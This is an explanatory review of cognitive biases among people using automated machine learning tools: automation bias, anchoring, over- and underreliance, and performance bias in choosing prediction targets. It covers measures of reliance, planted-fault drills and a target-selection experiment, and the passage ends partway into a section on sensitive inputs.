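# Cognitive biases in the use of automated machine learning, and how to reduce them

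## What AutoML automates and which human errors are at issue

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that prepares data, chooses a learning algorithm and tunes its settings for a prediction task that a person has defined. The person supplies a table of past cases, and the software returns a pipeline, the full sequence of steps from raw data to predictions. Auto-sklearn, TPOT and AutoGluon are well-known open-source tools. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell hosted AutoML services, and companies such as DataRobot and H2O.ai sell platforms for businesses. Specialists use AutoML to save time, and its developers also hope to reach people who have never trained a model by hand.

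In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) divide a machine-learning project into five stages (understanding the problem, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment) and note that AutoML mostly handles the modelling. People still choose what to predict, interpret the scores and decide whether to use the result. Psychologists have long studied how people err when working with automated advice, and the errors they have identified could plausibly affect any of these decisions.

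### One run, step by step

Suppose a phone company wants to know which customers are about to leave. An analyst first has to define "leaving", and chooses as the target a column that records whether the customer cancelled within 90 days. The tool will accept almost any column with usable values as a target, and it cannot check whether 90-day cancellations are what the company cares about.

The next step is preparing the inputs, the columns the model may use to make predictions. People mostly collect and join these by hand. The 16 AutoML users interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did roughly 80% of their data-preparation tasks manually and spent about half their time on them. Once a clean table exists, most tools can fill in missing values, turn categories into numbers and compute new columns from old ones, though some tools do more than others. *AutoML in Cybersecurity*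 (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which commercial products also worked out the structure of the data and built new input columns, while open-source tools mainly trained and selected models.

Tools are much worse at detecting a column that should not be there. Suppose the table has a "retention discount" field, which staff fill in only after a customer calls to cancel. A model that uses this field will score very well during the run but fail in use, because the field is still empty when the company needs the prediction. Practitioners call this data leakage. One data scientist told Xin and colleagues that the tool caught leakage only when a column correlated about 99.99% with the target, so users had to find subtler cases themselves.

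The analyst also picks the metric the tool uses to compare candidate models, or leaves the default in place. Another choice is which rows the tool trains on and which it holds back for scoring. Tools can split the data automatically, but a random split is wrong for some data. With records that run over time, it lets a model train on later months and "predict" earlier ones. The same data scientist prepared time-ordered test sets by hand.

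From here the software takes over. Weerts and colleagues give the search in its standard form:

$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{train},\, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{test}\right)$$

The tool takes an algorithm $A^{(j)}$ from its list with some settings $\lambda$ (the depth of a decision tree, for instance), trains it on one part of the data and measures its error $\mathcal{L}$ on the held-back part. It repeats this for $k$ different splits, averages the errors, and keeps the combination with the lowest average. With $k = 5$ and 200 combinations, the tool completes 1,000 training runs without any human decisions. The averages are validation scores, because the tool uses the held-back parts to choose among candidates, even though the formula labels those parts "test".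 A test score has to come from rows that weren't used to make any choice.

The search varies only $A$ and $\lambda$. The analyst or the tool's defaults set the target, inputs, error measure and data splits beforehand, and more computing will not correct a mistake in those choices.

The run ends with a leaderboard, a list of candidate models ranked by score. At the phone company, a blend of several models comes first with 0.91 out of 1, mostly because of the retention-discount field. The analyst then chooses a model, and may care about things the metric leaves out, such as whether anyone can explain the model to a regulator. Hosted tools can also automate the last step, deployment, but users often hold back. Among the people Xin and colleagues interviewed, one had to have a financial model vetted for security before deploying it, and another released models in stages under human supervision.

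### Automation bias, anchoring and misplaced reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available evidence, including evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, credits the psychologist Kathleen Mosier with introducing the concept. Later authors usually cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

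Researchers call these omission errors and commission errors. The analyst at the phone company would make a commission error by deploying the 0.91 model even after a colleague from the call centre had explained when staff fill in the discount field. An omission error can happen without any bad advice from the tool, for example if the analyst never looks at the discount field because the tool shows no leakage warning.

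Anchoring occurs when a value seen first influences a later judgement more than the information it carries justifies. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Suppose the analyst discovers the leak, drops the column and reruns the search, and the best score falls to 0.78. An analyst who sees 0.78 as a failure and spends a week trying to get back towards 0.91 is anchoring, because 0.91 never measured anything the company could use. A 0.91 obtained without the leak would have been real evidence about what the data allow, and it would have been reasonable to give it some weight.

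Overreliance is accepting automated output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, whatever the cause. Human-factors researchers use "misuse" and "disuse" in much the same sense. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises their view that disuse often follows false alarms, and that appropriate reliance depends on trust that matches the aid's actual reliability. Deploying the leaky model is overreliance. It is underreliance if the manager then bans AutoML from the project and the team spends two months on a hand-built model that predicts worse than the repaired model's 0.78. The underreliance may well cost the company more.

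The terms overlap, and people often use them loosely. Automation bias can cause overreliance, but a hurried analyst who saw no contrary evidence can overrely on a tool without it. Anchoring can lead people to rely on a tool too much or too little. For example, a poor score from a quick first run may put a team off a tool that would have served them well.

### Who uses AutoML, and how

Much of the detailed evidence about AutoML users comes from interviews that are now several years old. Xin and colleagues interviewed users between October 2019 and March 2020. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 people at organisations of all sizes, but only eight were active users. Ten were experimenting with AutoML, and eleven knew about it but neither used it nor planned to. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users between May and July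 2022.

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland distinguish three uses of AutoML. Specialists use it to automate routine modelling, people of varying skill use it to build quick prototypes to see whether a problem is worth pursuing, and people who could not otherwise build a model use it to make one.

Hardly anyone in these studies simply ran the tool and accepted its output. Many of the participants in *Whither AutoML?* also built models by hand, partly to catch the tool's mistakes. In the study by Sun and colleagues, an engineer at a finance company compared AutoML's credit scores with those of the existing model and trusted the new ones to the extent that the two agreed. This check is sensible, but it treats the old model as the standard, so when the old model is wrong and the new one is right, it reduces trust in the correct score.

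Distrust of AutoML is also well documented. Six of the 16 people Xin and colleagues interviewed returned to fully manual development for high-stakes projects. One of them gave the tool the highest rating for visibility but still would not sign off on model structures that made no sense to a human reader. Another participant gave up on AutoML after a model that the tool had scored at 94% accuracy performed far worse outside it. This last case looks like a fair response to bad evidence rather than underreliance. In the other cases nobody tested whether the rejected models were worse, so the interviews can't show whether those participants relied on AutoML too little. But people who refuse AutoML can miss good models. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* describes a comparison of six tools on ten phishing datasets in which the automated models often matched or beat models that experts had built. A researcher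 in the study by Xin and colleagues also valued AutoML as a corrective to personal habit, because it had found better models that the researcher would never have tried.

Worries about AutoML centre on people without training, but the samples include very few of them, which is a serious gap. Xin and colleagues count two novices among their 16 participants. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland had one person they would call a "citizen data scientist", and everyone in *AutoML in The Wild* reported at least two years of machine-learning experience. A participant in *Fits and Starts* predicts that people will "make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them", but this is an expert's opinion of other people, and nobody counted the mistakes. The prediction may still be correct. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a theory, with some empirical support, that people with little experience of a task rely too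 heavily on automation. But interviews are a poor way to test this, because people can only report the errors they noticed.

Evidence of AutoML use since 2022 is more indirect. *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024) puts downloads of AutoML packages at over 100,000 a month, but this doesn't show how many people use them. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025), conventional tools still require a basic understanding of machine learning, a barrier that language-model interfaces are meant to lower.

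### Where the claim about automation bias comes from

AutoML plausibly encourages automation bias, as many writers now claim, but the evidence is narrower than the more confident of them suggest.

Weerts and colleagues, who discuss AutoML that optimises for fairness as well as accuracy, grant that automation could free people to think harder about data and metrics. But they worry that practitioners could adopt a model the system suggests more readily than one built by hand, and with less scrutiny, because they expect the software to have optimised for the right objective as well as found the best model. Pressure inside organisations to deploy quickly would make this worse. They also describe a risk closer to an error of omission. If the system cannot handle some problem, such as unfairness to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, users may ignore it, since taking it seriously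 would mean going back to manual work. Building models by hand also teaches people about their data, and some of those lessons could be lost. They suggest adding deliberate friction to the interface, so that accepting the default takes some thought.

The evidence for this argument comes from two studies that did not involve AutoML: the 1999 flight-task experiment and a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which machine-learning practitioners took the output of interpretability tools at face value.

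Lindauer and colleagues come closer by citing a user study of an AutoML tool in which, they report, people with little knowledge of machine learning overestimated how well they understood the model the system proposed. They call this an instance of automation bias. *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) describes the study, in which 36 self-rated novices and experts thought aloud while using first a baseline and then the paper's own visualisation tool, in that fixed order. Overestimating one's understanding could lead to automation bias but is not the same thing, because a person can misjudge how well they understand a model and still reject it when the evidence is against it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lindauer and colleagues write that AutoML may reinforce automation bias, but they cite Weerts and colleagues for this, so the claim again rests on the flight simulator and the interpretability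 tools.

By August 2026, at least one paper had made the claim without "could" or "may". *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which covers the use of AutoML in human resources, reports as a finding that many AutoML interfaces reinforce automation bias. It appears to base this on an inventory of features, in which few products had nudges, on-screen disclosures or fairness alerts. The inventory is useful information about the products, but it doesn't show what their users do.

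There is very little direct evidence that AutoML users accept faulty models despite evidence against them. Neither Weerts and colleagues nor Lindauer and colleagues cite an experiment that gave AutoML users a faulty model together with evidence against it and counted how many accepted it. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland mention three controlled experiments on trust and decision making that they class under AutoML, two with paid online workers and one with students. One of these points the other way, since people who interacted with a model and gave it feedback became less confident in it, even when their feedback had made it more accurate.

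The rest of the evidence has to come from studies of other decision aids, and how well their findings apply to AutoML depends on who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where studies with experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. The professionals in the AutoML interviews resemble these experts, so the studies that found strong bias probably overstate the danger for them. Newcomers building a first model resemble neither group, because they have a real stake in the outcome but little knowledge with which to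 check it.

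## How overreliance, automation bias and anchoring are measured

An analyst who accepts the tool's top model in all 100 projects may not be biased, because this is a sensible policy if the choice is sound in 95 of them and the analyst has no way to recognise the other five. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain this by separating random errors from systematic ones. When an aid's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow it if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors have a pattern that a person can recognise, such as errors caused by an input column that staff fill in too late.

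Agreement is also hard to interpret because the person may have reached the same answer independently. A test of overreliance therefore needs cases in which the tester knows the aid is wrong, and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Most researchers get that record by asking for a decision, showing the advice and asking again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this method. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answers, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right.

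In the experiments behind these measures, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, rated jokes or estimated tumour cells. None of the experiments involved AutoML, but the measures are calculated the same way for it.

### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer terms:

$$\text{correct switching} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was wrong, the aid was right and the person switched}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the aid was right}}$$

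$$\text{holding firm} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was right, the aid was wrong and the person did not switch}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the aid was wrong}}$$

The first rate falls when people reject good advice, and the second falls when they give way to bad advice. Cases in which the person and the aid agreed from the start count towards neither rate, because the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgment.

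Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then with an aid:

| Before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | Keeps the answer | 55 |
| Only the aid right | 25 | Switches in 20 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

The rate of correct switching is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and the rate of holding firm is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The final score is 79, and the person would have scored 65 alone, so the aid clearly helped. But the aid alone would have scored 80, and someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 90. The person fell 11 points short of 90 by rejecting good advice five times and accepting bad advice six times. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the combined result beats both the person and the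 aid working alone, which this person would have achieved by holding firm in two more cases.

The agreement rate does not show any of this. The final answers match the aid's in 91 cases: the 55, the 20, the six in which the person gave way, and the ten in which both were wrong. Someone with perfect judgement would have matched the aid in 90.

The result also depends on how overreliance is defined. Ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use a simpler definition, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. By that definition, the person in the example overrelies in 16 of 20 cases (80%) and underrelies in 5 of 80 (6%). Schemmer and colleagues' method gives 60% and 20% for the same behaviour. There is little point in comparing percentages from different papers unless the papers define the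 terms in the same way.

Reporting both rates helps distinguish better reliance from more reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to more correct switching than explanations that only listed influential features. But people who saw examples kept their own answers less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, it found no detectable difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart.

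Results also depend on the mix of cases. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Participants who saw just the AI's verdict correctly switched to it 30% of the time and correctly kept their own answer 72% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues describe the first figure as severe underreliance. But these participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so for this set of reviews they were generally better off keeping their first answer. The 30% may be a poor guide to how they would treat an aid that was right 86% of the time.

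### How far advice moves an estimate

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If an analyst first expects 10% of customers to cancel, the model forecasts 20% and the analyst settles on 14%, the analyst has moved 4 of the 10 percentage points toward the forecast, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate changes it greatly. It is above 1 when people overshoot the advice and below 0 when they move away from it. Researchers often clip such values to 1 or 0, which can hide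 strong reactions.

The right weight depends partly on how accurate the aid is compared with the person. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites 0.5 as generally rational when advice is well meant and independent, and about 0.3 as the average weight people give. A weight of 0.5 suits an adviser who is about as accurate as the person. If the aid's typical error is half the person's, and the two sets of errors are independent and each average zero, the best weight is 0.8. In one earlier study, general practitioners gave an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54, which could have been too much or too little depending on how accurate the algorithm was.

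### Separating anchoring from learning

A weight above zero doesn't demonstrate anchoring either, because good advice ought to change people's minds. Researchers can get better evidence by randomly shifting the recommended value. The shift carries no information, so if final judgements follow it, the displayed number must have caused them to change.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, measured anchoring with a working recommender system for jokes. The system predicted how each participant would rate a joke. The researchers showed some predictions unchanged, some raised by one star and some lowered by one star, then subtracted the original prediction from the participant's rating. The difference was close to zero after unchanged predictions, positive after raised ones and negative after lowered ones.

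Across seven ways of displaying the prediction, the gap between high and low ranged from 0.446 stars for a simple binary display to 0.799 for a precise number. The inflated and deflated values were two stars apart, so people who saw a precise number moved about 40% of that distance. For jokes that participants rated without seeing a prediction, the system's predictions differed from the real ratings by only 0.005 on average, so a general tendency to predict too high or too low can't explain the gap.

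Jokes suit this test of anchoring because a computer's forecast is no reason to find a joke funnier. A validation score is normally real evidence, and analysts can't tell when a tester has shifted it, so they have a reason to believe it. To isolate anchoring, the tester must also remove that reason.

The phone company with the leaking discount field could measure anchoring by showing the leaky model's score as 0.91 to some analysts and 0.84 to others, chosen at random. The tester would then tell everyone that the field leaks and the score is invalid, and ask them to forecast the repaired model's score. If the forecasts averaged 0.80 in the first group and 0.78 in the second, the 0.07 difference between the invalid scores would have shifted the average forecast by 0.02, or about 29% of that difference.

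### Pathologists with and without time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* measured automation bias and tried to measure anchoring in the same experts. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

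To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 560 estimates with the AI, experts switched sides to match it 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Yet the AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. A team that used only one of these measures would have missed either the harmful switches or the overall gain in accuracy.

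The 7% looks low partly because the researchers divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The person in the worked example gives way to bad advice in six of 100 cases, so this method would give a rate of 6%. But giving way could do damage in only ten of those cases, and the rate among those ten is 60%.

Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was larger under pressure, at 27.79 points against 19.42. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied widely.

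Anchoring was measured with a statistical model that predicted each expert's final estimate from their own first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one. A separate measure of reliance also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's estimate, which would protect them from some bad advice but could also lead them to ignore some good advice.

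The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference suggests that experts judged well when to listen, though some of it may be an artefact. An expert whose first estimate was far off would probably get closer to the truth, and so to a good AI estimate, on a second look without any help. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. Some of the 38 harmful switches could also be ordinary inconsistency, such as an estimate that drifts from 24% to 27%. The researchers didn't shift the AI's values at random, so the weights combine anchoring with sensible use of advice.

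### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a tool is much easier than running any of these experiments, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected self-reports of some kind. But trust is an attitude, and it can differ from how much people actually rely on the tool. For example, an analyst who distrusts AutoML might still deploy its model to meet a deadline.

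Self-reports and behaviour can also change independently. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw explanations switched correctly 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who did not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the self-reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

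Even a questionnaire that predicted agreement perfectly wouldn't show whether people were following good or bad advice, which is the main question.

### A test with planted faults

A team can measure its own reliance on AutoML by planting faults for people to find. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises of this kind and compare them to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They have not tested the idea, and their detailed examples are medical and military. An AutoML version could start with copies of finished projects for which the team now has later data, so that it knows which models really worked. It would plant faults in some copies and leave others sound:

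| Project | What the analyst could notice | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking column | The data dictionary shows that staff fill in the field after the customer calls to cancel | Reject |
| Random split of dated records | Training rows are later than some validation rows | Reject |
| Same customers in training and validation data | Customer numbers repeat | Reject |
| Sound model with an unusually high score | Every input is available before the prediction date | Accept |
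| Sound model with an unfamiliar structure | The data, split and metric are all in order | Accept |

The sound but suspicious projects are essential because without them, an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect result. Hunter and colleagues advise choosing mistakes that are serious but not too obvious, and using several levels of severity when the right level is unclear. Analysts also need to be able to find the evidence against a faulty model. If no document shows when staff fill in the discount field, an analyst who misses the leak hasn't ignored any evidence.

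Each analyst first sees the task, the columns and the data split, but no scores, and writes down whether a model built this way would be fit to deploy, and why. The analyst then sees the leaderboard, with a recommendation to deploy the top model, and decides again. Correct switching is the share of sound projects first called unfit that the analyst now accepts. Holding firm is the share of faulty projects first called unfit that the analyst still rejects. The team reads the written reasons to check that the analyst rejected the faulty projects because of the planted fault.

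Asking people for a first judgement may make them look harder than they normally would, and designers also use it to reduce overreliance. A randomly chosen half of the analysts should therefore see everything at once, as in ordinary work. If they miss more faults than the other half missed before seeing any scores, the tool's output probably makes them check less, which would produce omission errors. The team could also present some of the pipelines as a colleague's work. This would directly test whether people scrutinise AutoML's models less than hand-built ones, as Weerts and colleagues worry.

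A small team will get only a rough estimate. If ten analysts each make a first judgement on four faulty projects and spot half of the faults, they have 20 correct first judgements to keep or abandon. Keeping eight of them gives a rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%. This estimate could reveal a serious problem, but it's far too imprecise to rank individual analysts.

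Faults will also be more common in the test than in real work, so analysts will probably be more alert than usual. Hunter and colleagues' medical example has one planted mistake in every thousand emails, which is more realistic, but at that rate a modelling team would need years to complete the test. Unannounced drills in live projects would show more natural behaviour, but someone might deploy a faulty model. For most teams, copies of projects with deployment switched off are safer.

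After a drill, the team has to tell the analysts which faults it planted. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make people anxious, push them towards unmonitored tools or leave them too sceptical of good advice. To test for excessive scepticism, they suggest a randomised trial with about 150 medical students. One group would work without AI, another with AI, and a third with AI plus one or two planted mistakes and feedback on them. If the third group did worse overall than the second, the drill might have taught people to reject too much advice. An AutoML team can reduce that risk by spending as much of the debriefing on good models the analysts rejected as on faults they missed.

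## Choosing the prediction target and the input variables

As the phone company's case showed, an AutoML tool can't check whether the target column captures what the organisation cares about. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, explain the reason with a little notation. The thing people care about, $Y^*$, might be whether a student's mental health is suffering, and no column records it. The data do hold observed outcomes $U_1, \dots, U_m$, such as answers to survey questions. Someone turns these into a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for $Y^*$, and the model predicts the proxy from the inputs $X$:

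$$Y = g(U_1, \dots, U_m), \qquad Y \approx f(X)$$

The tool can test $f$ against known values of $Y$. Nobody knows the values of $Y^*$, so people must judge $g$ from their knowledge of the field. An analyst comparing two possible targets therefore has a precise score for how predictable each one is, but only an opinion about how relevant it is. This creates a risk of what Guo and colleagues call performance bias, the tendency to prefer a target that scores well over one that fits the purpose.

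One algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs used future medical costs as its target. Costs depend on income as well as illness, so its estimates of need reflected inequalities in pay and employment, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

It can still be right to choose a less relevant target that a model can predict better. Clinicians would like a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 12 hours ahead, but there may be too few signs that early. A model that predicts sepsis three or six hours ahead gives them less time to act, but it may help more patients because its warnings are reliable.

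*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care. They tried to choose prediction targets that met five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. When a candidate target failed one of these, such as predictability, they might swap it for another. So professionals do let predictability influence their choice of target, but interviews can't show how often a swap was a mistake.

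### An experiment with 55 candidate targets

Guo and colleagues tested how different displays affect the choice. Their 48 participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects. All had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem.

Each participant played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance was dropping and offer them tutoring. For each task, participants built a target from ten yes-or-no survey items. The mental health items ranged from "Frequently feel worried about mental health" to "Frequently washing hands". Participants could use one item or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets (10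 single items and 45 pairs).

The inputs were fixed. When a participant tried a candidate target, the system trained a simple logistic regression model, without an AutoML search, and reported its sensitivity, which is the share of students meeting the target definition whom the model identifies. The researchers asked participants to pick the target they thought most applicable in practice, considering both relevance and sensitivity, but did not tell them how to weigh the two.

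Four versions of the interface differed in what they displayed:

| Version | Ranked list of candidates | Scores on display |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Model performance |
| Performance First | By sensitivity | Model performance |
| Relevance First | By estimated relevance | Relevance in the list, and both after opening a candidate |
| Pareto Front | By both together | Both, plus a star rating |

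A candidate target is on the Pareto front if no other candidate beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.62, and another has 0.45 and 0.70. Both can be on the front, because each beats the other on one measure. A third with 0.40 and 0.68 can't be, because the second beats it on both. The interface gave five stars to candidates on the front and fewer to the rest.

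A language model estimated relevance by converting the wording of each candidate and of the goal into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. However, the researchers told participants to rely on their own judgement of relevance.

Every participant did both tasks, using a different version for each task, so 24 people used each version. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and versions.

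### Drift towards high-scoring targets

Participants who saw a relevance estimate chose more relevant targets and accepted lower sensitivity. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Relevance of chosen target | Sensitivity of its model |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Front against Baseline | 1.16 higher | 0.84 lower |
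| Relevance First against Baseline | 1.14 higher | Lower, no effect size reported |
| Pareto Front against Performance First | 1.34 higher | 1.13 lower |
| Relevance First against Performance First | 1.33 higher | 0.84 lower |

These effects are large. If relevance followed a bell curve, a difference of 1.16 would mean that the average Pareto Front user chose a more relevant target than about 88% of Baseline users. A second analysis, which accounted for each person doing two tasks, found the same pattern. It also found a significant difference in sensitivity between Relevance First and Baseline, which the simpler test had not.

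The Baseline result matters most for AutoML. Participants in this condition had no ranked list or recommendation, yet Guo and colleagues report no significant difference between their choices and those of people who saw candidates ranked by sensitivity. On average, the Baseline participants began with highly relevant targets and moved towards targets with higher sensitivity as they tried more. Seeing a quick score after each attempt was apparently enough to draw them away from the goal, so hiding the leaderboard would not remove the problem.

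However, all four versions gave quick scores, so no group chose a target without them. Guo and colleagues suggest that people whose models took longer to train might stay with the relevant candidates, but they didn't test this. People may also try obvious options before odd ones, regardless of feedback. That could partly explain the order in which they tried targets, but not why Baseline users also ended with less relevant targets than people who saw the estimate.

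Participants showed little awareness of the difference. In all four groups, they described their final choice as "moderately relevant" on average, and their satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between groups. One participant, who used Performance First, described changing a decision after noticing that other targets had higher sensitivity, and then working out why one of them could be relevant. The participant may have discovered a real reason or justified the choice after the fact, and may not have known which of these had happened.

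Showing both measures also seemed to reduce effort. Pareto Front users took 286 seconds on average and Baseline users 402, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098). Pareto Front users looked at 8.5 different candidates on average, compared with 14.8 for Baseline and 20 for Relevance First, and both differences were statistically significant. Pareto Front users examined 16 candidates and Relevance First users 47 when repeat visits are included. Eighteen of the 24 Pareto Front users preferred it to the other version they tried, while only four of the 24 Baseline users preferred Baseline.

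Looking at fewer candidates is efficient if the list ranks them well, but people can miss the best option if it doesn't. One participant found the target he wanted on the fifth page of a list ranked by sensitivity, and said he would have settled for one on the first page if he had been less patient.

### How much the relevance estimate proves

The researchers scored relevance with the same language model that had produced the estimates on the screen. People who followed those estimates would score well even if the estimates were poor, so the effects in the table could be partly circular.

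Guo and colleagues checked this with human judgements. In each task, before choosing a target, every participant had judged which candidate was more relevant in each of 30 random pairs. The researchers combined these judgements into a second relevance score, without using the language model. The order of the four groups stayed the same, but the differences shrank. Pareto Front users still chose more relevant targets than Performance First users (*g* = 0.84), and so did Relevance First users (*g* = 0.78). The difference between Pareto Front and Baseline fell from 1.16 to 0.75 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066). The human judgements are therefore good evidence that displaying relevance leads to different choices from ranking by performance, but weaker evidence that people drift without any ranking.

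Alternatively, participants may have gone from deferring to one machine number to deferring to two. Several said the relevance score saved them work, and one called it a check on "gut instinct". Eighteen participants felt that the rankings or star ratings had biased their choices, and seeing only four stars made some doubt a target they had thought sound. Deferring to the estimate would have done little harm here, since it agreed with participants about as well as people agreed with one another. Its agreement with participants, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.43 for mental health and 0.53 for academic performance. In a separate check with four students, agreement between people was 0.45 and 0.49, respectively.

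But the estimate measures similarity of wording, and Guo and colleagues warn that it may miss causes and context that a domain expert would consider. "Medical costs" and "medical needs" are close in wording, so such an estimate could well have made the target in the health-care case look suitable. Predictions in the joke experiment were shifted at random, but Guo and colleagues did not shift any of their estimates, so it is unclear whether participants used them critically.

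It is also unclear how many of the high-scoring choices were errors. There was no agreed trade-off between relevance and sensitivity, so a participant who gave up some relevance for a model that would find more students may have chosen well. For the same reason, nobody can calculate rates of overreliance and underreliance from this experiment. The sensitivity scores were accurate, but they covered only part of what participants had to decide. Guo and colleagues suggest that performance bias may be a form of automation bias, in which people trust the apparent objectivity of a metric over their own judgement. They also offer a simpler explanation that fits the data equally well, which is that numbers are easier to compare than meanings, so people focus on improvements they can see.

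Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of a model's value because it ignores false alarms. A model that flagged every student would have a sensitivity of 1.

The researchers also made the conflict between relevance and sensitivity unusually sharp. They picked mental health items that already had this conflict. For the academic task, they reused the same data under new labels and gave the most relevant label to the item that was hardest to predict. This was a sensible way to study the conflict, but it can't show how often the conflict occurs in real projects. Performance bias does no harm when the most relevant target also scores best.

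The participants were students. Guo and colleagues expect that domain experts would be less influenced by performance metrics and would find a machine's relevance estimate less informative. *Who Leads?*, an earlier experiment with 20 people, also found that recommendations based on performance sped up decisions and drew people towards targets that did not fit the goal. This adds some support, but it comes from the same laboratory and a similar task, so it can't show whether professionals would behave this way.

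### A warning about sensitive inputs

Someone also has to decide which columns the model may use. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, studied this decision with a simplified AutoML tool they had built. They analysed data from 34 non-experts recruited online, after excluding 14 other recruits who failed attention checks or ignored instructions.

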